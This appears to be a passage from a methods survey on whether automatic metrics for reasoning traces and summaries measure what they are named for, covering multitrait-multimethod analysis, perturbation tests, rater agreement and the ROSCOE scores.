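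Something like this seems to have happened in SummEval. The best metric for fluency was METEOR (tau of 0.61), and the best for consistency was ROUGE-3 (0.71). Both compare a summary with a human-written one, and their designers meant them to measure relevance. As Ernst and colleagues point out, a text's fluency should not depend on how closely it matches another text.

The *multitrait-multimethod table* of Campbell and Fiske reveals this kind of failure. It needs at least two dimensions and at least two methods of measuring each. In the invented table below, people rated traces for step validity and coherence, and a researcher computed an automatic score named after each dimension. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, and the rest are correlations.

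| | Human validity | Human coherence | "Validity" metric | "Coherence" metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human validity | (0.80) | | | |
| Human coherence | 0.50 | (0.70) | | |
| "Validity" metric | 0.60 | 0.35 | (0.95) | |
| "Coherence" metric | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.85 | (0.95) |

Campbell and Fiske look for four things:

1. Two measures of the same dimension should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
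2. That correlation should be higher than either measure's correlation with a different dimension measured by the other method.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different dimensions measured by the same method.
4. The dimensions should show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods measure them.

Meeting condition 1 is evidence of convergent validity, and the other conditions concern discriminant validity. The "coherence" metric meets condition 1 because it correlates at 0.45 with human ratings of coherence. It fails condition 2 because it correlates at 0.55 with human ratings of validity, so on these figures it measures validity better than coherence.

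The "validity" metric does better. Its correlation of 0.60 with human validity is higher than 0.35 and 0.55, so it meets condition 2. But it fails condition 3, because its correlation with the other metric is higher still, at 0.85. The method probably gives both metrics something in common, such as sensitivity to length or to the wording of the question. Campbell and Fiske thought that failing condition 3 was typical of research on individual differences, so a failure there is more a reason for caution than proof that the metric is invalid. Condition 4 needs at least three dimensions, because two give only one correlation in each part of the table, which leaves no pattern to compare.

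Measures of different traits can correlate strongly because they share a method. Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1934 study in which pupils rated one another for courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The pupils' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that the traits themselves were closely related.

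If both methods in a table were metrics built on the same embedding model, their shared quirks would raise all the correlations between them, including those for the same dimension. One would then need to look at how far the same-dimension correlations exceed those between different dimensions, which Campbell and Fiske call relative validity.

Small gaps between correlations need a significance test. Oliva and colleagues mention the Williams test, which compares two correlations that share a variable. The "coherence" metric correlates with the two human ratings at 0.55 and 0.45, and the ratings correlate with each other at 0.50. With 100 traces, the test gives a *t* of about 1.2, below the usual threshold of about 2. With roughly 300 traces, *t* reaches 2.1. A researcher with 100 traces could say only that the metric has not been shown to measure coherence better than validity, which is still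 a problem for its name.

### How noise limits a correlation

The table includes reliabilities because random error lowers correlations. If the errors in two measures are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Since the true correlation can't exceed 1, the square root is the upper limit mentioned earlier. Suppose a metric has a reliability of 0.6 and the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5. The product is 0.30, and its square root is about 0.55. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.44 by this limit gives an estimated correlation of 0.80 without noise. The observed correlation can exceed the limit by chance in a small sample, or because the errors are not independent, for instance when both the metric and the raters favor long traces.

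The correction can change the outcome of a multitrait-multimethod comparison. For the "coherence" metric above, it raises the correlation with human coherence from 0.45 to 0.55 and the correlation with human validity from 0.55 to 0.63, so the metric still fails condition 2. But if the coherence ratings had a reliability of 0.5 instead of 0.7, the corrected correlation with coherence would be 0.65, just above the 0.63 for validity. In that case, the metric would have failed before correction only because the coherence ratings were noisier than the validity ratings. A researcher who doesn't know the reliabilities can't distinguish these two cases.

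Xiao and colleagues include such checks in their four-part framework, MetricEval. *Stability* is whether a metric gives the same text the same score when run twice, which is a concern for language-model judges. *Consistency* is whether different items in a test set lead to similar conclusions about the systems. *Construct validity* covers the multitrait-multimethod table and factor analysis. *Concurrent validity* is agreement with an already validated measure, so this evidence can only be as good as that measure.

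The framework also converts reliability into a margin of error. The standard error of a score is its standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − reliability). METEOR's average scores for the 17 systems had a standard deviation of 0.38 (after rescaling) and a reliability of 0.966, so their standard error is 0.07. Xiao and colleagues advise against making much of a difference between two systems smaller than this. If anything, this threshold is lenient, because both systems' scores contain error and the standard error of their difference is about 0.10. The reliability of 0.966 also applies to averages over 100 articles, and a single text's score doesn't benefit from that averaging.

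### Holding another dimension constant

If validity might explain why a metric correlates with coherence, a researcher can try to remove its influence. *Partial correlation* does so by predicting both the metric's scores and the coherence ratings from the validity ratings, and then correlating what is left over. With M for the metric, C for coherence and V for validity,

partial correlation = (r_MC − r_MV × r_CV) / √((1 − r_MV²)(1 − r_CV²)).

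The metric in the example correlates at 0.56 with coherence and 0.8 with validity, and coherence and validity correlate at 0.7. The numerator is therefore 0.56 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0, so the partial correlation is zero. A metric with the same 0.56 correlation with coherence but only 0.4 with validity would have a partial correlation of about 0.43, so it would measure something about coherence that validity ratings don't measure.

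One can also check quickly, without a regression, by comparing tau values. Newson shows that if a third variable alone explains why two others rise together, both must have at least as large a tau with the third as with each other. So if a metric has a higher tau with coherence than with validity, the validity ratings alone cannot explain why the metric rises with coherence.

Ernst and colleagues use a different method, which they call *bucketing*. To hold relevance constant, they sort the 1,700 summaries into five groups by relevance rating, rounded to a whole number. They calculate the metric's correlation with another dimension, such as coherence, inside each group and average the five results, giving larger groups more weight. If the correlation mostly disappears, differences in relevance were probably producing it. Unlike partial correlation, bucketing doesn't assume that the dimensions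 have a straight-line relationship, and it lets researchers examine each group separately.

For metrics designed to measure relevance, holding relevance constant changed the correlation with coherence by a median of 82%, with fluency by 72%, and with consistency by 66%. Holding one of those three constant changed the correlations with relevance by only 8% to 18%. Partial correlation gave similar results.

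A metric that responds to coherence itself can keep most of its correlation with coherence after bucketing, even if summaries of equal relevance also differ less in coherence. A second group of metrics counts repeated phrases, which roughly measures incoherence. When Ernst and colleagues held relevance constant, these metrics' correlations with coherence changed by only 14%.

Neither method can remove the influence of a dimension that nobody has rated. Ernst and colleagues found this problem with metrics that count new phrases, where consistency and fluency both looked like the hidden cause. They suspect that both reflect an unrated quality, how far a summary departs from the article's wording. Noisy ratings are another limitation, because holding a noisy rating of validity constant leaves some real differences in validity. The control can also remove too much. If someone defines coherence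 to include logical correctness, holding validity constant removes part of coherence itself, and a good metric may look bad.

*Factor analysis* looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain why many scores correlate. It models each score as a weighted sum of the factors plus a part specific to that score. Xiao and colleagues applied it to the ratings that three experts gave the SummEval summaries, and specified in advance one factor for each of the four dimensions. The model fitted the data very well. But the factors for coherence and relevance were highly correlated, so the good fit didn't show that the experts had distinguished the two.

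Factor analysis also doesn't show what a factor represents. If five metrics all load on one factor, that factor might be coherence, length or how closely a trace sticks to the topic. Finding out requires looking at how the scores arise. Deutsch and Roth (2021) did this for ROUGE and BERTScore, a metric based on embeddings, by examining which words the metrics matched between two summaries. They concluded that the scores mostly measure whether the summaries discuss the same topics, although people usually interpret the scores as measuring how much information the summaries share.

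### Perturbation tests

All of these methods use unaltered traces, which can differ in validity, coherence, length and difficulty all at once. In a *perturbation test*, a researcher instead changes one thing in a trace and compares the scores before and after. The problem, the model and nearly all the words stay the same, so they can't explain a difference in score.

A convincing test makes harmless changes to a trace as well as damaging ones. The table uses the earlier pen trace, with its subtraction corrected to 26. It follows Lee and Hockenmaier's definition of coherence, which requires earlier steps to supply what a step needs.

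| Change to the trace | "Step validity" score | "Coherence" score |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 26 with 24 | Should fall | Should stay the same |
| Delete the multiplication that gives 36 | Should stay the same, if validity allows for what the question says | Should fall |
| Rename Maya in both question and trace | Should stay the same | Should stay the same |
| Reword a step without changing its meaning | Should stay the same | Should stay the same |

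The first two rows test whether a metric separates the dimensions, much as condition 2 does in Campbell and Fiske's table. The last two show how large a change in score must be to be meaningful. If the wrong subtraction lowers a validity score by 0.04 on average but rewording a step typically moves it by 0.06, the metric is more sensitive to wording than to arithmetic, and the 0.04 drop doesn't show that it measures validity.

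Ernst and colleagues tested the metrics that had correlated best with each dimension in SummEval. They shuffled sentences to damage coherence, swapped people's names to damage consistency, and put every verb in its dictionary form to damage fluency ("Paul Merson have restart his row"). They damaged one system's summaries at a time and checked whether that system fell below any that had originally scored significantly lower. None of the 17 systems did for coherence or fluency, and two did for consistency. The metrics were therefore largely insensitive to drastic declines in the quality they were supposed to measure.

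The result depends on the damage being serious enough that a system should fall in the ranking. To check this, the researchers asked people to compare nine damaged systems with undamaged ones that had ranked lower. People preferred the undamaged summaries in 100% of cases for fluency, 73% for coherence and 62% for consistency. The evidence for consistency is weaker because people were evenly split on one of the three pairs.

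It is also hard to damage only one quality. In an example from Ernst and colleagues, the program that swapped names apparently mistook "Tottenham", a football club, for a person and produced "The Merson midfielder". This is factually wrong, but it is also strange English, so a fluency metric's score could change too. Similarly, removing a step from the pen trace could change a metric's score simply because the trace is shorter. Deleting a redundant step from another trace would show whether length was the reason.

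A difference in scores that is not statistically significant may just mean that the test was too small. To avoid this problem, a researcher can use an equivalence test, which sets a margin in advance and checks whether the data rule out any larger difference. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) applies this test to translations of coherent documents and of mixed ones. All 14 metrics tested gave the two kinds of document equivalent scores, with the mixed documents slightly higher. Human raters also gave them equivalent scores, so correlating the metrics with those raters could not have shown that the metrics miss the difference.

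A perturbation test shows whether a metric reacts to one kind of artificial error. If it doesn't react, that is strong evidence that it doesn't measure its named dimension, provided the inserted errors really damaged the reasoning. A reaction is weaker evidence that it does, because models' real mistakes can be subtler and more varied than the ones researchers insert. For example, the scores of Golovneva and colleagues correlated much better with inserted errors than with the errors people found in real traces.

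Dai and colleagues suggest testing metrics in stages. A metric should first detect gross damage, such as shuffled sentences. This test requires little human work, and a metric that fails it can be dropped before anyone pays for new ratings. The metric's scores should then correlate with existing ratings of systems that vary in quality, and next with new ratings of the best current systems, which are harder to tell apart. Finally, the metric should match people's judgments of which of two individual texts is better and detect finer problems.

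## How far can human ratings serve as the standard?

Most of these tests use human ratings as the standard a metric has to match. But a rating, like a metric, is a measurement of something nobody can observe directly. Raters can disagree, and even when they agree, they may be judging something other than the dimension they were asked about.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give an item the same label, but this looks impressive whenever one label is very common. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, had six annotators judge 2,598 responses to questions that combine several facts, such as which of two films has the older director. Two annotators judged each response. On whether the evidence and the earlier steps support a given step, they agreed 95.1% of the time. But they called about 90% of steps supported,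 so two people labeling at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which differ in detail, both correct for chance:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Here this gives (0.951 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.73. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can also mislead. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed on 92.6% of labels, yet kappa was 0.067. Nearly all the labels were "correct", so chance alone would produce about 92% agreement. The sample had too few errors for the low kappa to show that the experts disagreed about what counts as an error. Agreement on the rare label is more informative. In Chu and colleagues' study, when one annotator called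 a step unsupported, the other did too about 75% of the time.

### Which dimensions do raters agree on?

Studies of reasoning traces have used very different raters. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) built the REVEAL dataset with five judgments per item from a pool of 13 English speakers. *GRACE* (2026) used four trained annotators with bachelor's degrees, *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) used three experts to judge reasoning about code, and *MedPRMBench* (2026) used practicing physicians. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), three graduate research assistants rated the coherence of moral arguments.

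| Source | What people judged | Raters per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Whether the final answer is correct | 2 | alpha 0.99 |
| Chu and colleagues | Whether the trace establishes the submitted answer | 2 | alpha 0.80 |
| Chu and colleagues | Whether the trace pursues what the question asks | 2 | alpha 0.74 |
| Chu and colleagues | Whether the evidence and earlier steps support a step | 2 | alpha 0.73 |
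| *Beyond Output Correctness* | Whether reasoning about code is correct | 3 | kappa 0.91 and 0.95 |
| *GRACE* | Groundedness (called faithfulness) | 2 | kappa 0.82 |
| *MedPRMBench* | Whether a medical step contains an error | 2 | kappa 0.69 |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Groundedness in Wikipedia passages | 5 | alpha 0.49 |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Step validity | 5 | alpha 0.46 |
| *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories* | Coherence, from 0 to 100 | 3 | intraclass correlation 0.40 |

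People agree almost perfectly on whether an answer matches a reference answer, and the lowest agreement in the table is for coherence. For the dimensions in between, the rating task seems to affect agreement at least as much as the dimension does. Groundedness has a kappa of 0.82 in *GRACE* and an alpha of 0.49 in REVEAL. Annotators for *GRACE* answered a yes-or-no question about a supplied text, while those for REVEAL chose between full support, partial support, contradiction and no support. Easy cases don't explain the higher agreement in *GRACE*, because its test set consists of traces on which language-model judges had disagreed.

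Some of the high agreement figures may also overstate how reliable the raters are. The physicians started from system-generated error labels and corrected them where necessary, so two physicians could agree because both had accepted the same suggestion. The three coding experts had written the guidelines together before labeling.

People also agree closely when they describe a step instead of grading it. For *ReasoningFlow* (2026), four of its authors labeled each step's role, such as planning or reasoning, and their agreement had an alpha above 0.8.

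For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues asked people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics to find the first wrong step in a solution. Three annotators judged each solution, and the researchers added up to two more until three agreed. The first three were unanimous on 95.9% of the error-free solutions to grade-school problems, but on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions to Omni-MATH problems. Part of the gap arises because annotators who see an error must also agree on which of eight or nine steps it first appears in. Even these figures overstate agreement, because they exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that the researchers discarded, mostly for lack of three matching judgments. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which set a similar task in science and logic, discarded about 15%.

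*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes PRM800K, a dataset with about 800,000 usable labels for steps in mathematical solutions. Labelers first had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. This screening removes careless labelers, but it also removes people with a different and perhaps defensible view of what counts as an error. The labels also combine validity with progress. A correct step is "positive" if it makes progress and "neutral" if it does not, so a researcher who wants a standard for validity alone has to merge the positive and neutral labels.

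### Why coherence is hard to agree on

Lee and Hockenmaier call judgments of coherence "inherently subjective and pragmatic" compared with the other criteria. When two datasets of science explanations differ on whether the same obvious statement is a necessary step, neither set of annotators has made a mistake, because they assumed readers who need different amounts of explanation. Raters who disagree about the pen trace that skips the multiplication also assume different readers.

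Jacovi and colleagues examined the steps on which no more than two of five annotators chose the same label. The need for world knowledge complicated the labeling of 26% of the 199 disputed steps about facts and 15% of the 52 disputed steps about logic. Unclear references affected 31% of the disputed logic steps, and problems with calculations or units affected 42%. A step could have several causes of disagreement, but these causes suggest that much of the disagreement was about what a reader may assume when a step leaves something unstated.

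A rule can settle that question. Chu and colleagues let annotators supply an inference that follows directly from the trace's claims, but not a missing premise, even if the evidence contained it. With this rule, annotators judging whether a trace's claims establish the correct answer reached an alpha of 0.76. But the rule is a convention and doesn't establish how much a good explanation should spell out, so a metric validated against these labels would be validated only for that convention.

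The moral reasoning study shows what can happen without such a rule. Its metric scores an argument high if it keeps to one ethical framework, such as utilitarianism, and low if it switches. The three assistants gave each argument a single coherence score, and their averages for three categories of argument were 81.2, 81.3 and 81.2. Readers may not care about changes of framework, or a single score from 0 to 100 may be too coarse to reflect them. According to the study, its data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it does not claim that the metric tracks coherence as people perceive it. An intraclass correlation of 0.40 means that roughly 40% of the variation in one rater's scores reflected real differences between arguments. Even a perfect metric could therefore be expected to correlate with one rater's scores at no more than about 0.63.

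Automatic scores also tend to match human ratings less well on softer dimensions, such as relevance and coherence, than on correctness. On the harder of the two mathematics datasets from Do and colleagues, GPT-4o matched the human labels on 92% of steps for correctness, 87% for relevance and 84% for coherence. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) found only small correlations with human judgments of relevance and consistency. Poor scores or noisy ratings could explain these results, and a researcher needs to know how well the raters agreed on each dimension to tell which.

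### Do raters keep the dimensions apart?

A rater who spots the wrong subtraction in the original pen trace might also mark the trace down for coherence, even though the earlier steps supply everything each step needs. This would be a *halo effect*, in which an overall impression affects ratings of separate dimensions.

In the expert ratings of summaries that Xiao and colleagues analyzed, each expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated with a Kendall's tau of 0.65 to 0.71. This is nearly as high as the correlation between different experts' ratings of coherence, which was 0.69 to 0.81. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been rating the same underlying characteristic twice.

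Their table also lets readers check whether the overlap comes from each expert's private impression of a summary. If it did, an expert's coherence ratings should correlate more with that expert's own relevance ratings than with a colleague's. The average correlations are nearly the same, at 0.67 with the expert's own ratings and 0.65 with a colleague's, so the source of the overlap is mostly common to all three experts. Better summarization systems may be better at both dimensions, or the experts may all be rating the same feature under two names.

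The fluency ratings look worse. The first expert's fluency ratings had correlations of 0.53 and 0.63 with the other two experts' fluency ratings, but 0.65 to 0.74 with the three experts' relevance ratings. By Campbell and Fiske's second condition, these human ratings would fail as a measure of fluency, and so would a metric that matched them closely.

Raters can even score a quality without the information they need to judge it. Dai and colleagues describe a study in which one group rated summaries without seeing the source text, while another judged whether the summaries covered its important points. The two groups' results correlated at 0.926. The second group may have been largely rating how good the summaries sounded, though well-written summaries may also have had better coverage.

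Jacovi and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of leakage by splitting the work into separate tasks, because they found that thinking about logic and about facts can interfere with each other. In their example, a trace gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference is correct, and a rater judging logic has to ignore the false fact. Chu and colleagues instead had the same annotators work in stages, and showed them the submitted answer only after they had judged the steps.

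Rating the dimensions separately in this way seems to work. In Chu and colleagues' final labels, the correlation between whether a trace has only supported steps and whether it establishes the submitted answer is just 0.04. The instructions probably help, since they tell annotators to accept a trace's claims as true when judging whether its answer follows. The correlation between having only supported steps and pursuing the right question is higher, at 0.36, but still far lower than we would expect if annotators were recording a single impression.

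Human ratings are also hard to compare across studies, because evaluations often use the same name for different questions. Howcroft and colleagues called for standardized definitions and evaluation sheets in their 2020 paper, *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*. Xiao and colleagues cite it among several works on the poor standardization and reproducibility of human ratings. Dai and colleagues give an example from summarization. Raters for SummEval judged "consistency" partly by whether a summary reproduced all the facts accurately, while another study asked only whether the facts in the text agreed with the source, and excluded personal and social statements. A summary that leaves out a fact might lose marks in the first study but not in the second.

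### Faithfulness cannot be read off a trace

A model that writes its steps to match an answer it already has can produce the same text as a model that computes each step, so a reader has no basis for rating the two traces differently. Readers can still judge *plausibility*, or how convincing the steps are as an account of how someone might reach the answer. More raters or better-qualified ones would make plausibility ratings more reliable, but those ratings would still not measure faithfulness.

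Readers can sometimes find evidence that a trace is unfaithful. In an example from Chu and colleagues, a trace correctly works out that the director of *Moonstruck* was born before the director of *Please Give*, and the model then answers *Please Give*. The stated steps evidently did not determine that answer. But a trace that matches its answer could still have been written after the answer was reached, so readers cannot confirm that a trace is faithful by reading it.

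Testing faithfulness therefore requires an experiment on the model. *RFEval* (2026) gives models flawed reasoning and checks whether the reasoning, explanation and answer that follow are consistent with one another. Eight graduate students helped to validate the automatic labels by recording which answer each part supported and whether it pointed out the flaw, both of which are visible in the text. They were not asked how faithful a trace seemed. *GRACE* has high agreement on "faithfulness", but it uses the word to mean groundedness, which people can check by comparing two texts.

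### When disagreement isn't error

Disagreement between raters may not count against their ratings, because more than one answer may be reasonable. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which concerns test items rather than traces, asked people whether items were relevant to a stated use. Two annotators could disagree, each with plausible reasons, about whether classifying the sentiment of a text is relevant to "detecting emotional support in conversations".

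The reply is convincing for coherence but less so for arithmetic. Taking 10 from 36 leaves 26 for any reader, so a rater who accepts 24 has made a mistake, which a vote or an adjudicator can correct. But suppose five raters give the trace with the missing multiplication a 5 for coherence and five give it a 2. The average is 3.5, which is nobody's opinion, and adding raters would make it more precise without changing that. A metric that gives this trace a high score would be right for readers who don't need the multiplication and wrong for readers who do.

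A single "gold" score for coherence is reasonable only once researchers have said who the reader is. Dai and colleagues make a similar point about summaries of medical consultations, which a doctor may understand but the patient may not. To find out whether a disagreement is error or variation, researchers can ask the same people again and collect their reasons. A rater who changes the label a week later was probably guessing, while one who repeats it with the same explanation probably has a different standard. Jacovi and colleagues collected a written justification for every label.

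Many datasets get a single label by removing disputed cases, which also makes the test easier for metrics. Jacovi and colleagues set aside the 18% of answers that contained a step with low agreement. They published these separately with all five labels, but tested automatic verifiers only on the rest. Because the comparisons exclude these answers and the solutions that Zheng and colleagues and *LSR-Ben* discarded, they mostly show how metrics perform where people find the answer clear. They provide much less evidence about borderline steps, where someone might most want a second opinion.

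### Traces that few people can judge

Some traces are too difficult for most raters. Zheng and colleagues' annotators only had to check solutions to Olympiad problems, but they became hesitant when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. For PRM800K, the researchers showed labelers the final answers but withheld reference solutions to avoid steering them toward one method. Showing raters a reference can affect their ratings. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that people score a summary lower when it appears beside a reference summary, even a false one.

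Raters are also less likely to agree on every step of a longer trace. Chu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 95% of steps, but they disagreed on at least one step in 23% of the responses, which averaged fewer than five steps each. If disagreements were independent and equally likely at every step, two raters with the same 95% agreement rate would agree on all of a 20-step trace 36% of the time, and on all of a 100-step trace less than 1% of the time.

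Experts are also scarce. *MedPRMBench* needed 86 physicians, and the domain experts in the study of AI scientists reviewed only 25 of its 626 traces. Cheaper raters can be unreliable. Dai and colleagues report that one team hired five crowdworkers to rate summaries of conversations and collected 7,000 ratings in a day. The 14 systems' average consistency scores ranged only from 3.206 to 3.400 on a five-point scale, and the team did not believe the systems were really that close. Three students then took about ten days to produce 4,200 ratings.

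## Do scores from similarity, contradiction and fluency track their names?

Golovneva and colleagues built ROSCOE, a suite of 18 automatic metrics, alongside their list of error types. Their appendix gives the correlation of each score with each kind of human judgment they collected, so readers can check whether each score tracks the quality it is named after.

The ROSCOE suite dates from 2022, and most of the traces in its tests came from GPT-3. Its code is in ParlAI, a repository that has been read-only since November 2023. But researchers still use the scores. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) used them to measure qualities such as faithfulness and repetition, then relied on LLM judges instead because the ROSCOE scores were noisy and sensitive to style. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*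 (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) used the suite as a baseline for a new metric.

### What the scores compute

Some ROSCOE scores need only the question and the trace. Others also need a *reference solution*, a correct solution to compare the trace with. The table covers the main scores of the simpler kind. In it, "question" includes any passage that comes with the question, and a step's *alignment* is its cosine similarity to the most similar sentence in the question, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

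alignment = (1 + highest cosine with any sentence in the question) / 2.

| Family | Score | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic alignment | Faithfulness-Step | Average alignment of the steps with the question |
| | Info-Step | Average of Faithfulness-Step and the same quantity in the other direction, from question to trace |
| Semantic similarity | Info-Chain | (1 + cosine between the whole trace and the whole question) / 2 |
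| | Repetition-Step | (1 − highest cosine between any two steps) / 2 |
| Logical inference | Self-Consistency | 1 − highest probability that any two steps contradict each other |
| | Source-Consistency | 1 − highest probability that any step contradicts any sentence in the question |
| Language coherence | Perplexity-Chain | 1 / perplexity of the whole trace |
| | Perplexity-Step | 1 / average perplexity of the steps, each taken alone |
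| | Grammar | Average probability that a step is grammatical |

"Info" is short for informativeness, and a high score is always supposed to be good. The contradiction probabilities come from an NLI model, which labels a pair of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction.

The alignment scores increase with closeness to the question. A trace that only copied the question would get a perfect Faithfulness-Step of 1. A step whose vector is at right angles to every sentence in the question would still get an alignment of 0.5. One GPT-3 trace copied most of a long passage about a Russian military campaign. The annotators marked it as redundant, but its Info-Step was 0.966.

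A step can also be right without resembling the question. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) objects that models often reason from their own knowledge or from earlier steps, so similarity to the question is an unreliable guide to either knowledge or logic. Golovneva and colleagues give an example in which someone wraps a tie for Father's Day and the model has to judge the claim that the present was for Christmas. The model rejects the claim "because it was Father's Day", which is correct, but Faithfulness-Step is only 0.635. In another trace, the model reads an order for two sandwiches, two bags of chips and two cookies as one of each. That trace has a Faithfulness-Token score of 0.801, among the highest in its dataset. (Faithfulness-Token adds comparisons between single words to those between sentences.)

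Self-Consistency looks only for contradictions between pairs of steps. It is unrelated to the method of the same name, which samples several traces and takes the most common answer. Suppose a trace states that Ann is taller than Bob, Bob is taller than Cy, and Cy is taller than Ann. No two of these statements contradict each other, so the trace would pass even with a perfect NLI model. The original pen trace would also pass, because no earlier step contradicts the false statement "Taking 10 pens from 36 pens leaves 24 pens". The annotators also counted a conclusion without enough support as a logic error, but that is not a contradiction either.

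Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model, here GPT-2, to predict. The model gives each word or part of a word a probability based on the text before it, and perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. The Perplexity-Chain score is 1 divided by perplexity, so a perplexity of 4 gives a score of 0.25. Stock phrases and repeated sentences are easy to predict, so they raise the score whether or not they help the argument.

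### Longer traces look worse

Self-Consistency depends on the single worst pair of steps. A trace of *N* steps has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, and in each of them the NLI model may find a contradiction that isn't there. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless pairs, independently of one another, the share of flawless traces with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2).

If each pair of steps had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 10% of flawless 5-step traces (10 pairs) and 85% of flawless 20-step traces (190 pairs) would have at least one. Even at a rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of flawless 100-step traces would. Real false alarms probably cluster, because one oddly worded step can seem to contradict several others, so the true shares would be lower. But the score would still tend to fall as traces get longer, even if they were just as consistent.

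Source-Consistency has the same problem because it compares every step with every sentence in the question. Five steps and a ten-sentence passage make 50 pairs. If each pair had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of flawless traces would get at least one. Repetition-Step also scores a trace by its worst pair, so a longer trace is more likely to be penalized for two steps that happen to sound alike.

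Some of the test results look like effects of length. When Golovneva and colleagues removed a step from explanations in EQASC, a dataset of science questions, the shortened explanations always had a higher Repetition-Step score than the intact ones (a Somers' D of −1.00). Self-Consistency mostly rose as well (−0.71). The EQASC explanations printed in the paper have two steps, so removing one would leave no pair to compare. Perplexity-Step also rose when they removed a step (−0.95), and it fell when they added one, either a copy of an earlier step (0.94) or an irrelevant sentence (0.97). On this dataset, Perplexity-Step seems to depend more on the number of steps than on how fluent they are.

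### How Golovneva and colleagues tested the scores

The human judgments cover traces from five datasets. GSM8K has grade-school math problems, and DROP has questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic based on a passage. ESNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and CosmosQA and SemEval test commonsense understanding of everyday stories. The number of traces per dataset ranges from 151 (ESNLI) to 210 (DROP).

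The five expert annotators marked errors, rated coherence, and rated the overall quality of each trace from 1 to 5. They took about two and a half minutes per trace. Golovneva and colleagues had first tried anonymous crowd workers, but found it hard to get accurate labels from them even at more than $30 an hour. They do not report how well the five experts agreed, so nobody can calculate the highest correlation a metric could reach with these labels.

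Some types of error were very rare. Of 965 traces, the annotators found 27 with a hallucination, 10 with a repetition and 10 with an arithmetic error. DROP has 4 traces with a hallucination and 2 with a repetition. In a sample of DROP's size, the D of a score unrelated to the error varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14 if 20 traces have the error, 0.29 if 4 do, and 0.41 if 2 do. On GSM8K, Self-Consistency has a D of 0.98 with repetition, but this value rests on two traces.

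The second test used reference solutions from six datasets. The researchers damaged half of them in one of 12 ways, such as repeating, removing or negating a step, shuffling the steps, or replacing a number. They then checked whether the damaged half scored lower. The samples are much larger than in the first test, and the type of error is known. But the damage is artificial, and some scores use an embedding model that the researchers had trained on the same kinds of damage.

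### What the headline correlations measure

The paper's main tables report maximum correlations, and the appendix shows which type of error each one comes from. For the "logical inference" family, the maximum values of D are 0.58 on DROP, 0.35 on GSM8K, 0.53 on ESNLI, 0.44 on CosmosQA and 0.37 on SemEval. Only the ESNLI value is a correlation with logic errors. The GSM8K value is a correlation with factuality errors, and the other three are correlations with redundancy.

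Another headline value for the alignment scores, on ESNLI with an off-the-shelf embedding model, is a correlation of 0.80 between a repetition score and hallucination. Only four ESNLI traces contain a hallucination.

The appendix can serve as part of a multitrait-multimethod table. It gives the correlations between metrics and human judgments, but omits reliabilities and the correlations among the human judgments and among the metrics. A reader can therefore check Campbell and Fiske's first condition, that a score correlates with the dimension it is named after, and the half of their second condition that requires the score to correlate less with the other dimensions people judged. Golovneva and colleagues released their annotations, so someone could compute the rest.

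### Self-Consistency and redundancy

The table shows the D between Self-Consistency and five of the human judgments. Positive values mean that better traces scored higher, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Dataset | Logic errors | Rated coherence | Redundancy | Factuality errors | Missing steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.19 | 0.25* | 0.58* | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| GSM8K | 0.22* | 0.27* | 0.35 | 0.35* | 0.22* |
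| ESNLI | 0.53* | 0.35* | 0.37* | 0.09 | −0.35* |
| CosmosQA | 0.19* | 0.08 | 0.42* | 0.17 | −0.25* |
| SemEval | −0.09 | 0.25* | 0.37* | 0.10 | −0.08 |

If its name is accurate, a score from the "logical inference" family should correlate most with logic errors, and it does on ESNLI. NLI models are built to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is the task in ESNLI, so it makes sense that the score does best there.

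On the other four datasets, Self-Consistency correlates more with redundancy than with logic errors. These differences are uncertain because each dataset has only 13 to 25 traces with redundancy and 17 to 57 with logic errors. Assuming the two kinds of error occur independently, the differences on DROP and SemEval are a little over twice their standard error. The differences on GSM8K and CosmosQA could easily be due to chance.

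Length may explain part of the pattern. A trace that copies a passage, like the one about the Russian campaign, has many unnecessary sentences, and so many pairs that the NLI model can misjudge. The published correlations do not control for length, so this is a guess.

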